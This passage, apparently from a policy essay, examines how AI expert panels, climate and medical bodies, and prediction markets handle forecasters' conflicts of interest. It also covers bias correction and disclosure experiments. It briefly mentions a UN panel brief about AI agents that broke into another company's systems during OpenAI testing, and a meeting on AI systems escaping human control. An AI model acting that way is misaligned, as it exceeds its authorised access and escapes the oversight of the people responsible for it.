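None of these candidates is both fully informed about AI and free of any stake in forecasts about it. If "interested" means having anything to gain, the argument's conclusion is close to true, but the word then applies to people in very different positions.

The broadest version counts stakes in the outcome, which almost everyone has, but these are usually no reason to distrust a forecast. Stakes in the forecast are also common, but they vary widely in size. Large AI companies now dominate stock market indices, as Mester pointed out, so anyone with a pension may gain a little when investors become more hopeful about AI. Suppose an economist has $600,000 in an index fund, a third of it in AI companies. News that raises those companies' shares by 1% would earn her $2,000, while an engineer with $5 million in one of them would make $50,000.

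A few forecasters have far more at stake. Harford retells a story about the court astrologer of Louis XI of France, who had predicted a death so accurately that the king decided to execute him. Louis first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, so Louis let him live. He would have given that answer whatever the stars seemed to show, so it was no evidence of when either man would die.

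These differences affect how far a forecast should move a reader. In the earlier example, a reader who heard "likely" moved from 20% to 50% if the forecaster was disinterested, and to 26% if the forecaster profited from alarm. Now suppose a retired professor who once signed a warning letter would say "likely" 82% of the time when the capability is coming and 24% of the time when it isn't. Her forecast should move the reader from 20% to 46%. A yes-or-no test puts her in the same category as the forecaster who profits from alarm, although her forecast should move the reader almost as far as a disinterested person's.

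Stakes also differ in direction and in source. The campaigner on the imaginary panel gains from a high answer and the superforecaster gains slightly from a low one, so their influences partly offset each other. Five campaigners would not offset each other in this way, even though both panels would have five interested parties under a yes-or-no test. The source matters because an official can ask an engineer to sell her shares before she joins a panel, but can't remove the stake a professor has because of a letter she signed.

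The argument is strongest for people who know what the next models can do. Nearly all of them work for companies that pay partly in shares, so the best-informed forecasters tend to have the largest financial stakes. That link comes from how companies pay their staff and guard their secrets, and a government could weaken it. A public official who tested unreleased models would know much of what the company's engineers know but own no shares in it. She would still have a stake, because her agency's budget might grow if the danger looked greater, but it would be far smaller than shares worth many years of her salary.

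## How expert panels and prediction markets define a disqualifying interest

Governments that want advice on AI can't count on finding experts with no stake in it, so they have to decide which stakes disqualify someone. The European Union and the United Nations both set up scientific panels on AI in 2025, and their rules on such stakes differ a great deal. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, admit most of the people a panel would worry about, but exclude some people for different reasons.

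### The EU bars people who work for AI companies

The EU's panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, and can warn it that a model has become dangerous. Article 68 of the Act requires members to be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. A provider is anyone, including a public body, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge.

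Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) says that members of the scientific panel may not, during their two-year term, work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits that qualification and bars employees and contractors. Taken literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with a provider. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, because it would struggle to find 60 AI experts who had never subscribed to a chatbot.

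Applicants only have to declare their other interests:

| Interest | How the call treats it |
|---|---|
| Current job or contract with an AI provider | Barred |
| Jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the field in the past five years | Declare |
| Shares | Declare if worth more than €10,000 in one company, or if they carry at least 5% of its votes |
| Research support in the past five years | Declare, including support to the applicant's institution |
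| Advocacy in the past five years | Declare testimony given for an organisation, and any post spent representing interests or defending an opinion |
| Interests of a spouse, children or parents | Declare if they could seem to undermine the applicant's independence |

The limit on shares applies to each company separately. Someone with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies could answer no to the question about shares while owning €90,000 in total, though a final question covers anything else that might undermine their independence. An engineer who leaves a lab the day before applying but keeps $5 million of its shares is no longer an employee and only has to declare the shares.

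Research support includes grants from nonprofits, so a safety researcher would have to declare money from Coefficient Giving. It also includes non-financial help, which seems to cover the free tokens that AI companies give METR. The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally, so an evaluator can apply even if her employer has an agreement with a lab.

The question about advocacy covers formal posts, so the director of a pause campaign has to declare the position, but a blogger who has predicted extinction for ten years may have none to declare.

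Answering yes to any of these questions does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission officials decide whether the interest could compromise the applicant's independence or could reasonably be seen to do so. If so, they either reject the applicant or impose restrictions, such as barring the member from certain votes or from drafting an opinion.

Keeping members out of a vote can bias the result. The panel needs the votes of a majority of all its members, 31 out of 60, to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. If ten members have to abstain because of ties to the model's developer, 31 of the other 50 must agree, or 62%. Each abstention has the same effect as a vote against the alert, even if the member would have supported it.

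The European Commission has published the panel members' names, biographies and declarations. Most members work at universities, and the rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. They include Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and another member, Matthias Samwald, also helped write the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. This gives them some intellectual stake in the success of the EU's approach, which the panel now advises on.

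This panel may well have to judge forecasts. The call lists forecasting AI capabilities and risks among the desired skills, and in October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on AI systems that had escaped human control and on recursive self-improvement.

### The UN admits company staff and keeps their declarations private

The UN's panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and write an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires them to disclose all conflicts of interest, both when they apply and throughout their term. It allows at most two members from the same country or employer and excludes UN staff, but it does not exclude AI company staff. It also does not require the disclosures to be published, and it does not specify who should decide how to handle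 them.

An earlier draft of the disclosure rule (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts". During negotiations, diplomats made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives. The final wording still mentions interests that "may affect" impartiality, but a candidate who sincerely thinks that his shares don't affect him may find it easier to leave them out than under the draft.

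The *Panel Members* page of the UN Scientific Panel on AI lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies and doubts that the panel can escape the industry's influence. The EU's rule would bar these four members.

Panel members serve "in their personal capacity", so they speak for themselves and not for their employers. This gives a member from Meta a good reason to ignore instructions from Meta, but it doesn't remove the member's financial interest in the company through salary or shares.

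Governments raised conflicts of interest when they appointed the panel in February 2026. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee because he helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom said the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). It also urged members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own.

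### The objection from Umeå

The panel published its first findings in July 2026. Within days, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it had not shown its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that there were no declarations of individual members' interests. The panel's report named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each had given or on what conditions. The researchers said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and that they did not doubt its members' integrity.

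The researchers also objected that the panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and groups close to them, even though it had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One of the researchers' examples was an estimate of how fast AI agents are improving. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months.

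This part of the objection is only partly convincing. METR, the best-known source of such estimates, takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on them for access to models. A panel that refused all evidence of this kind would know very little about the newest systems. But Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for the source of the evidence, not to refuse it, and an accurate estimate would still hold up under that correction.

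They proposed that the panel explain how it reaches conclusions, publish records of its discussions and show where members disagree. They also proposed that the UN and its member states publish each member's interests and set up a permanent committee that can keep members with conflicts of interest out of particular discussions. Donors would pay into a common pool, and the panel's scientific work would be firmly separated from the UN office that runs its secretariat.

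The critics disclosed interests of their own. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The website that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network, which is connected to one of the panel's donors.

In public, the UN mostly answers such concerns by pointing to its existing rules. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's FAQ page says that requiring members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests helps keep the panel's advice impartial, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. In September the panel released a brief about AI agents that broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the panel's members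 "independent experts" and does not mention their declarations.

Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. His investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. In October, the critics in Umeå, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their objections in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

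### How climate and medical bodies draw the line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had a conflict-of-interest policy since 2011. *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) distinguishes a conflict from a bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. An author has a conflict if they could make "a direct and material gain" from the contents of an IPCC report, which is close to having a stake in the forecast. Someone who believes a view is correct but gains nothing personally from it has no conflict. The IPCC deals with biases by choosing teams whose members disagree.

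Only current interests count. An author who has applied for a job at an oil company has a current interest, but one who might apply someday does not. Authors must declare relevant shares but can leave out pension funds and other broad investments that they do not control. An author with a conflict can sell the shares or stay out of the relevant discussions.

The policy also lets an author with an unresolved conflict contribute if their contribution is unique and a committee thinks it can prevent the conflict from harming the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for allowing the exception. The IPCC otherwise keeps declarations confidential and destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle.

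Medical bodies tell the public more about their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the World Health Organization discloses these interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations. In public disclosure, the EU's AI panel resembles the medicines agency and the UN's AI panel resembles the IPCC, except that the IPCC has a committee and written procedures for judging its authors' declarations.

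### Why a prediction market can use interested traders

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an AI system carries out AI research unaided within three years. People often read that price as a 20% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so he buys, which pushes the price up.

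A prediction market doesn't need to screen traders for outside interests. A chip investor whose hopes have made him too optimistic will lose money on average to traders who judge the odds better. If he knows more than they do, he will make money and his trades will make the price more accurate. Traders who risk more money have more influence on the price, and those who are often wrong lose money, whereas a panel's median gives every member's answer the same weight.

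Someone might still accept a loss to move the price. Suppose the real chance is 20%, and the government will require licences if the market price reaches 25 cents. A campaigner buys 100,000 contracts at an average of 25 cents and pushes the price to 30. She pays $25,000 for contracts worth $20,000 on average, so her expected cost of getting the licensing rule is only $5,000.

In a busy market, other traders would notice that the price was too high and sell until it fell. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They gave some traders a bonus for pushing the price up, but the others allowed for it and prices stayed about as accurate as before. Many questions about AI attract few traders, though, so there may be nobody with enough money or interest to correct the price.

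Traders' stakes in the outcome can also affect prices. A translator who fears losing her work to AI may buy contracts that pay out if AI improves quickly, because the money would arrive just when she needed it. She might sensibly pay 25 cents for a 20% chance of a dollar, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If enough people did this, the price would be higher than the actual probability.

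Prediction markets are almost useless for forecasting extinction. A contract that paid out if AI killed everyone would be worth nothing to a buyer, even if the risk were 50%, because nobody would be alive to collect. Markets work much better for capability forecasts with clear deadlines.

### Secret information and power over the result

Suppose an engineer learns that her lab will announce an AI researcher next week. She spends $4,000 on 10,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents, and her purchases raise the price from 20 cents to 60. Anyone using the market as a forecast is better off, because the price has moved towards the truth. But she collects $10,000, and her $6,000 profit comes from people who could not have known what she knew. The jump in price may also harm her employer by revealing its plans.

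If people who already knew the answer often traded, outsiders would stop trading against them. With fewer traders, the market would be easier to manipulate and less accurate on questions without insiders.

Traders who can influence the result cause a different problem. A manager who can delay a product launch by a week could bet that it will miss its deadline and then delay it. If the AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had been on a market, anyone who helped decide those ratings could have bet on the answer and then chosen it. Such a bet does not make the forecast better informed, because the trader is changing the event rather than predicting it.

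American law bans only some trading on private information in prediction markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them, also oversees markets in wheat and oil, where farmers and drillers have always used what they know about their own business. Its Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, forbids trading on important confidential information that someone obtained by deception or uses in breach of a duty. An engineer who promised to keep her employer's secrets would normally break this rule by betting on them, but a hobbyist who worked out a launch date from public clues would not.

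Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC regulates, also bans people from trading on inside information or on results they can influence. In February 2026 it announced that it had fined and suspended two traders. One was an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had bet on markets about MrBeast's videos. The other was a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own race. The CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory on the cases, reminding traders that the agency's rules against fraud and manipulation cover prediction markets.

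AI companies have the same problem with their staff. Wired reported that month that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. OpenAI said its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain. Such a policy may be hard to enforce because traders on Polymarket's international site use cryptocurrency accounts that do not show their names.

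### The imaginary panel under each rule

These rules would treat the five members of the imaginary panel very differently. The table assumes the campaigner has a paid job with the campaign and the evaluator has no personal contract with an AI company.

| Panel member | EU rule | UN rule | IPCC rule | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer with equity | Barred | May serve; discloses privately | Resolves the conflict or stays out, unless irreplaceable | May trade, but not on the lab's secrets or on results the engineer can influence |
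| Chip investor | Declares large holdings; officials decide | May serve; discloses privately | Sells the shares or stays out, unless irreplaceable | May trade |
| Safety evaluator | Declares grants and free model access; officials decide | May serve; discloses privately | Declares funding; a committee or bureau decides | May trade, but not on confidential test results |
| Pause campaigner | Declares the post; officials decide | May serve; discloses privately | Declares the post; the belief itself is no conflict | May trade, but not to manipulate the price |
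| Superforecaster | May serve if expert enough | May serve if expert enough | May serve if expert enough | May trade |

The superforecaster has the smallest stake but might still not qualify for the EU's panel. Applicants need a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific work on AI or its effects. A generalist who is good at predicting elections and wars may have neither.

The choice of rule could also decide whether developers need a licence. The honest answers were 10% from the investor, 15% from the engineer, 20% from the superforecaster, 30% from the evaluator and 60% from the campaigner. The UN's rule could keep all five, giving a median of 20% and no licence requirement. The EU's rule removes the engineer, and if officials admit the other four, the median rises to exactly 25%, which is enough to require a licence. If the IPCC's rule removes both the engineer and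 the investor, the median is 30%. The median rises because the two people with the clearest financial stakes happened to give the lowest answers.

Each rule also misses some stakes. The EU would bar someone with a small consulting contract but would not automatically bar an investor with millions in AI shares. Its questions cover posts but not beliefs, so it can overlook a person whose reputation rests on a famous forecast. The IPCC's definition deliberately excludes convictions and hopes of a future job, so an evaluator who plans to apply to a lab next year would have nothing to declare until she applied.

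The UN's wording is broad enough to cover almost any of these interests, but as long as the declarations stay private, outsiders can't tell what members have disclosed or whether anyone has acted on it. Prediction markets collect no such declarations, so someone reading the price can't tell whether the last large purchase came from a well-informed superforecaster or from a campaigner willing to lose the money.

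## Which stakes justify exclusion, discounting or disclosure

An official who receives a forecast from an interested party can leave it out, correct it, or publish it with a note about the stake. The EU, the UN and the IPCC combine these responses differently, but none of their rules addresses how far a stake is likely to shift a forecast. Statisticians who combine medical studies often face the same problem, because many studies have flaws that push the result one way, and their method also works for forecasts.

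### Correcting for a lean

Probabilities are awkward to correct directly, since subtracting ten percentage points from a 5% forecast gives a negative number. Statisticians often convert them to log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 5% has −2.94. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which turns 5% into 12.5% and 50% into 73%.

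On this scale, a simple model of a forecast is:

report = truth + bias + error

The truth here is the forecast that someone who read all the evidence perfectly would make. The bias is the forecaster's lean in one direction, and the error is everything else, which raises the report as often as it lowers it. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) uses the same structure for medical studies. A reader who knew the bias exactly could subtract it. Most readers have only a rough idea of its size, so they should subtract their best guess and also give the report less weight. The right weight is proportional to 1/(error variance + bias variance). The error variance measures how widely the forecaster's errors scatter, and the bias variance measures how unsure the reader is about the bias.

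Suppose an insider at an AI lab puts the chance of some dangerous capability at 30%, and an outsider puts it at 5%. The insider knows a lot, so the error variance is only 0.25, but the reader expects a bias of +1, with a variance of 0.25. The outsider has no bias and an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent and the reader has no other information, the calculation has three steps:

1. The insider's 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Subtracting the expected bias of 1 gives −1.85, or about 14%.
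2. The insider's weight is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and the outsider's is 1/1 = 1. The insider therefore gets two thirds of the total.
3. The weighted average is (2 × −1.85 − 2.94)/3 = −2.21, or about 10%.

| What the reader does with the insider's forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 5% |
| Subtracts the bias and gives it two thirds of the weight | about 10% |
| Takes a plain average of the two log-odds | about 13% |
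| Gives it two thirds of the weight but forgets to subtract the bias | about 18% |

Weighting alone can't correct a bias, because it ignores the bias's direction. Turner and colleagues make the same criticism of researchers who weight studies by a quality score. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a paper on combining forecasts, recommends removing bias before combining them.

Excluding the insider is an extreme version of the same correction, and it is right only if the reader has no idea how biased the insider is. If the reader knew that the bias was exactly 1, the insider would get 80% of the weight and the combined forecast would be about 11%. If the reader's uncertainty about the bias had a variance of 4, the insider would get 19% of the weight and the combined forecast would be about 6%.

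Turner and colleagues tried their method on an injection that protects the later babies of women with Rhesus-negative blood. The British body that had assessed the treatment drew its main conclusions from the two studies it considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues used all eight comparative studies, and asked assessors to estimate the biases in each so that they could include doubtful evidence without treating it as good. Correcting for these biases made the estimated effect about 10% stronger and almost tripled its variance.

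A reader can estimate the bias in someone's AI capability forecasts from their past misses, but risk forecasts have no such record, so the size of the correction is a matter of opinion. In the example, raising the expected bias from 0 to 2 would lower the combined forecast from 18% to 5%. Anyone who dislikes the insider's conclusion has a reason to argue for a larger correction.

A forecaster's lean needs correcting even if no stake caused it. Superforecasters have so far predicted too little AI progress. If the outsider in the example leans low by 0.5, correcting for that raises the combined forecast from about 10% to about 11%.

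Averaging the forecasts of ten engineers at the same lab tends to cancel out their separate errors but not any bias they share. With the variances in the example, the average of ten engineers who share a bias should get a weight of 3.6, less than twice the weight of 2 for one engineer. A reader who treated their biases as independent would give the average a weight of 20.

Subtraction is the wrong correction for people who exaggerate in both directions. A forecaster who wants attention might turn 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, which doubles the log-odds each time. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the reader should then divide the log-odds by the same factor, using a different factor for each source if necessary.

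Averaging also assumes that the forecasters are estimating the same thing from much the same evidence. If two people start at 50% and independent evidence moves each to 80%, the combined forecast should be 94%, but averaging gives 80%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) warns that averages tend to be too close to 50% for this reason, even when each forecaster is well calibrated. An insider and an outsider are especially likely to have different evidence, so the 10% in the example is only a first approximation.

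### Forecasters who expect a correction

The calculation also assumes that the insider would give the same number whether or not they expected the reader to correct it. An insider who wants the reader to end up at 30%, and knows the reader will subtract 1, can report 54%. If the reader notices and starts to subtract 2, the insider can report 76%.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver with different interests. The receiver knows what the sender wants but cannot check the report before making a decision that affects them both. The sender can't credibly give an exact figure, and in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

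For example, suppose an evaluator privately knows the chance of some disaster, while officials consider every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the real one, she can credibly report only "below 30%" or "above 30%". Officials will then assume the middle of the reported range, 15% or 65%. If the real figure is 29%, she wants them to believe 39%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted to add only 2 points, she could credibly report one of five ranges. If she wanted to add 25 points or more, officials would learn nothing from her.

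Few forecasters are as calculating as those in the model, and a forecaster who expects to be scored has a reason not to exaggerate. The model is much more realistic for risk forecasts that nobody can check.

Facts that others can verify are harder to distort. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. Suppose a lab runs ten safety tests and publishes only the eight that its model passed. A reader who knows there were ten tests and the lab wants the model to look safe will assume that it failed the other two. The lab gains nothing by hiding those two results, and one sceptical reader is enough to reveal the facts.

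A reader who doesn't know how many tests there were may take the eight passes at face value. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not generally protect such readers, but can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Three labs that all hope to avoid licensing might keep quiet about the same failures, while a pause campaigner would publish them. But the campaigner has to find out about them first, and labs keep many of their results secret. Opposed interests therefore protect readers best when someone outside the lab can test the model or staff are free to speak.

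A panel should therefore treat the same person's evidence and opinion differently. If the engineer on the imaginary panel produces records of an AI system running experiments for a week, the panel should examine them, ask what the lab left out and invite an opponent to look for mistakes. Because she owns shares, it should check the records more carefully, but it shouldn't refuse them. The panel can't check her estimate of 15% in the same way, because nobody can verify how she arrived at it. Evidence she can describe but not show, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement, must also count as opinion for anyone who can't see it.

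### An experiment on disclosure

If readers could make these corrections themselves, forecasters would only have to disclose their stakes. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. The study recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

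One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and half of these had this disclosed to the estimator in a note in large bold type. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, according to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
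|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their suggestions exceeded their private estimates by about $3 when the estimators did not know about the conflict of interest, and by about $7 when they did. Estimators who were warned discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, which did not offset the $4 rise in the advice. Their guesses became significantly less accurate. Their earnings also fell, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

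The jars were a slightly odd test because people tended to undervalue them, so an inflated suggestion could be closer to the truth than an honest one. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied widely.

A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of houses near the university. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict inflated their private estimates by about $31,000 without disclosure and $52,000 with it. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but they still earned only $0.87 per house, compared with $1.37 without disclosure. Learning the true values of earlier jars or houses did not noticeably help estimators in either experiment.

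Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers behave like this. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects a discount and raises the figure to offset it, like the insider who reports 54%. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser feels less guilty about misleading people who have already been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further studies of both mechanisms.

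Readers also struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate the population of the United States and other figures, after suggesting answers 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. The students' answers still shifted toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

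Later research is less one-sided. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two options, and people who knew that the expert was biased towards an option partially discounted a recommendation for it, largely as theory predicts. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy found that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) respond to the favourable experiments by arguing that disclosure works best when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are often unintentionally biased, and AI forecasters are probably closer to this case.

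Cain expects disclosure to help people who deal with the same kind of advice repeatedly and know how much to discount it, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies. He therefore warns against concluding that disclosure generally does harm. An official at the EU's AI Office could learn how skewed lab staff's forecasts usually are. A newspaper reader who is told that the forecaster owns shares in Anthropic has no such experience, and may not know whether to adjust the forecast up or down. Disclosure is therefore most useful when a professional makes the correction and publishes the corrected figure alongside the original.

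### The case for a firm rule

Discounting takes a lot of skill and good faith from whoever sets the corrections, and excluding anyone with a large stake takes less. Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that courts already use exclusion rules, which make jurors ignore "perfectly good Bayesian evidence" such as rumours about where the defendant was. Science has similar norms, and in her view they exist largely because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest. Since nobody can verify the personal virtue of thousands of researchers, these norms rely on things anyone can check, such as whether researchers published a plan before running an experiment and whether others can repeat it.

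Cotra's comparison is about which kinds of evidence to admit, but it also applies to forecasters. A ban on lab shareholders would exclude some of the best forecasts, just as the rules of evidence let some guilty people go free. She suspects that courts without such rules would give governments more freedom to punish inconvenient people, rather than deliver quick and accurate justice. Similarly, an official who could set any correction he liked might apply large ones to forecasters whose conclusions embarrassed his minister.

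A firm rule could also make a panel's answer more persuasive to people who don't like it. If the panel recommends licences and a member owns shares in Anthropic, opponents will point to the shares. The panel could explain that it subtracted 1 from that member's log-odds, but this is unlikely to satisfy them.

Simple rules are also harder, though not impossible, to game. A clerk can check whether someone owns shares, while people who would prefer 0 or 2 can dispute an expected bias of +1. But Cain warns that people will go to some trouble to avoid the exact conditions that require disclosure, and they can do the same to avoid exclusion. For example, an engineer might move her shares into a family trust.

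Cotra herself thinks such conservative norms have a serious chance of "getting us killed". Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus, and AI may not allow that much time. Careful research can also go out of date quickly. When METR tried to repeat its trial of AI coding tools with newer tools, the design no longer worked because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

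### What a firm rule costs

In the example with the insider and the outsider, excluding the insider discards two thirds of the information. A reader would need three independent outsiders, each as good as the first, to learn as much as from the insider and one outsider together. Outsiders who all read the same published results are not independent, so in practice the reader would need more than three. If only the insider has seen the unreleased model, adding outsiders may never make up for the loss.

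Strict entry rules have had a similar effect in medicine. Turner and colleagues say that a minimum standard for including studies draws an arbitrary line and can discard valuable evidence, and they point out that it leaves the biases of the included studies uncorrected. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) cites a count of one common type of analysis in the Cochrane database, which found that three quarters included fewer than five studies.

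People would also disagree about which stakes are disqualifying, and whoever writes the rule decides which ones count. Each time the US drug regulator excluded someone for an intellectual conflict, the decision that followed favoured industry. Exclusion doesn't end a person's influence either, since an engineer barred from a panel can still lobby ministers, with nobody recording or correcting what she says.

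A panel can leave out extreme answers instead of people, which avoids naming anyone. A truncated mean drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) finds this optimal under certain conditions when some experts are trying to mislead, although in more general settings even the best method remains vulnerable to them. On the imaginary panel, the truncated mean drops the honest answers of 10% and 60% and gives about 22%, and the result is the same if the campaigner exaggerates to 95%. But the method doesn't protect a panel from a group that leans the same way. If a second campaigner who believes 60% replaces the investor, the truncated mean rises to 37%.

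### Criteria for choosing

The model and the experiments suggest six things to ask about a forecaster with a stake:

1. **How large is the stake compared with the person's means?** Shares worth $50,000 may be half of a young researcher's savings but a trivial sum to a venture capitalist. A job matters more to someone who couldn't easily find another. The larger the relative stake, the larger the bias a reader should expect.
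2. **Does anyone know which way it pushes?** A reader can subtract a lean only if its direction is known. If a stake could push either way, the reader can only lower the forecast's weight.
3. **Can the forecaster control the result or how others measure it?** As on a prediction market, someone with that power can bring about the result they predicted, and no correction solves this problem.
4. **Can anyone check the forecast in time?** Checking discourages exaggeration and, over many forecasts, reveals the size of the bias.
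5. **Could somebody else supply the same knowledge?** If so, excluding the forecaster costs little.
6. **Does the forecast trigger a decision?** A stake does more harm when the number leads directly to a law or a licence, and the forecaster has more to gain by moving it.

The last criterion can matter even for forecasters who care only about accuracy. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses forecasts that influence a decision maker whose actions then change the outcome, and finds that the forecaster's best forecast is biased. Suppose the government will require licences if the panel's median reaches 25%, and the superforecaster's answer will decide whether it does. The chance of fully automated AI research within three years is 30% without licences and 10% with them. If she says 30%, the government requires licences and the chance falls to 10%, but if she says 10%, it stays at 30%, so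 no answer can be right.

Under the usual scoring rule, where a lower score is better, she can expect about 0.21 if she forecasts just below the threshold and 0.11 if she forecasts 25%. An accuracy prize therefore rewards her for triggering the licences with a forecast 15 points above the chance that results. The government could avoid this by asking for the chance if it does not require licences, but it could not score those answers if it then required licences.

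Control over the result alone justifies exclusion. Without such control, exclusion makes sense when a person has a large stake, the forecast triggers a decision before anyone can check it, and others can supply the same knowledge. If the person's knowledge is hard to replace, the panel should take their evidence and either discount their opinion or leave it out of the vote. Disclosure is enough when the stake is small, or when anyone can soon check the forecast and no serious decision depends on it in the meantime.

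### Money, careers and causes

A financial stake is the easiest to deal with because the owner can often sell it. A government that needs a lab engineer's judgment on a decision such as licensing can reasonably ask her to sell her shares first, or to testify without voting if she refuses. It shouldn't just subtract a standard amount from her forecast, because her shares could bias it in either direction. People with ordinary pension funds need only disclose them, if that. Reasonable people would disagree about how to treat someone who sold her shares last month, since her friends and habits of thought still come from the company.

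Forecasters cannot sell their career stakes, and excluding everyone whose job depends on AI being dangerous, or on it being overhyped, would remove most of the people who have studied these questions closely. Career stakes therefore usually call for a discount, and for exclusion only where the decision would directly benefit the forecaster's own employer. It is harder to say how direct the benefit must be. A licensing law that requires safety tests would help the whole field of evaluation, and some people would see little difference between that and a contract awarded to the forecaster's employer.

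For ideological commitments, disclosure and a mix of opposing views are normally enough. A person may have formed the commitment from the evidence, so a reader should discount the forecast only if the person's past forecasts lean one way. Those who treat intellectual conflicts as equal to financial ones would bar a researcher from voting on the claim that made her famous. Someone with a paid post in a campaign has a career stake as well as a belief.

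### Applying the criteria to the imaginary panel

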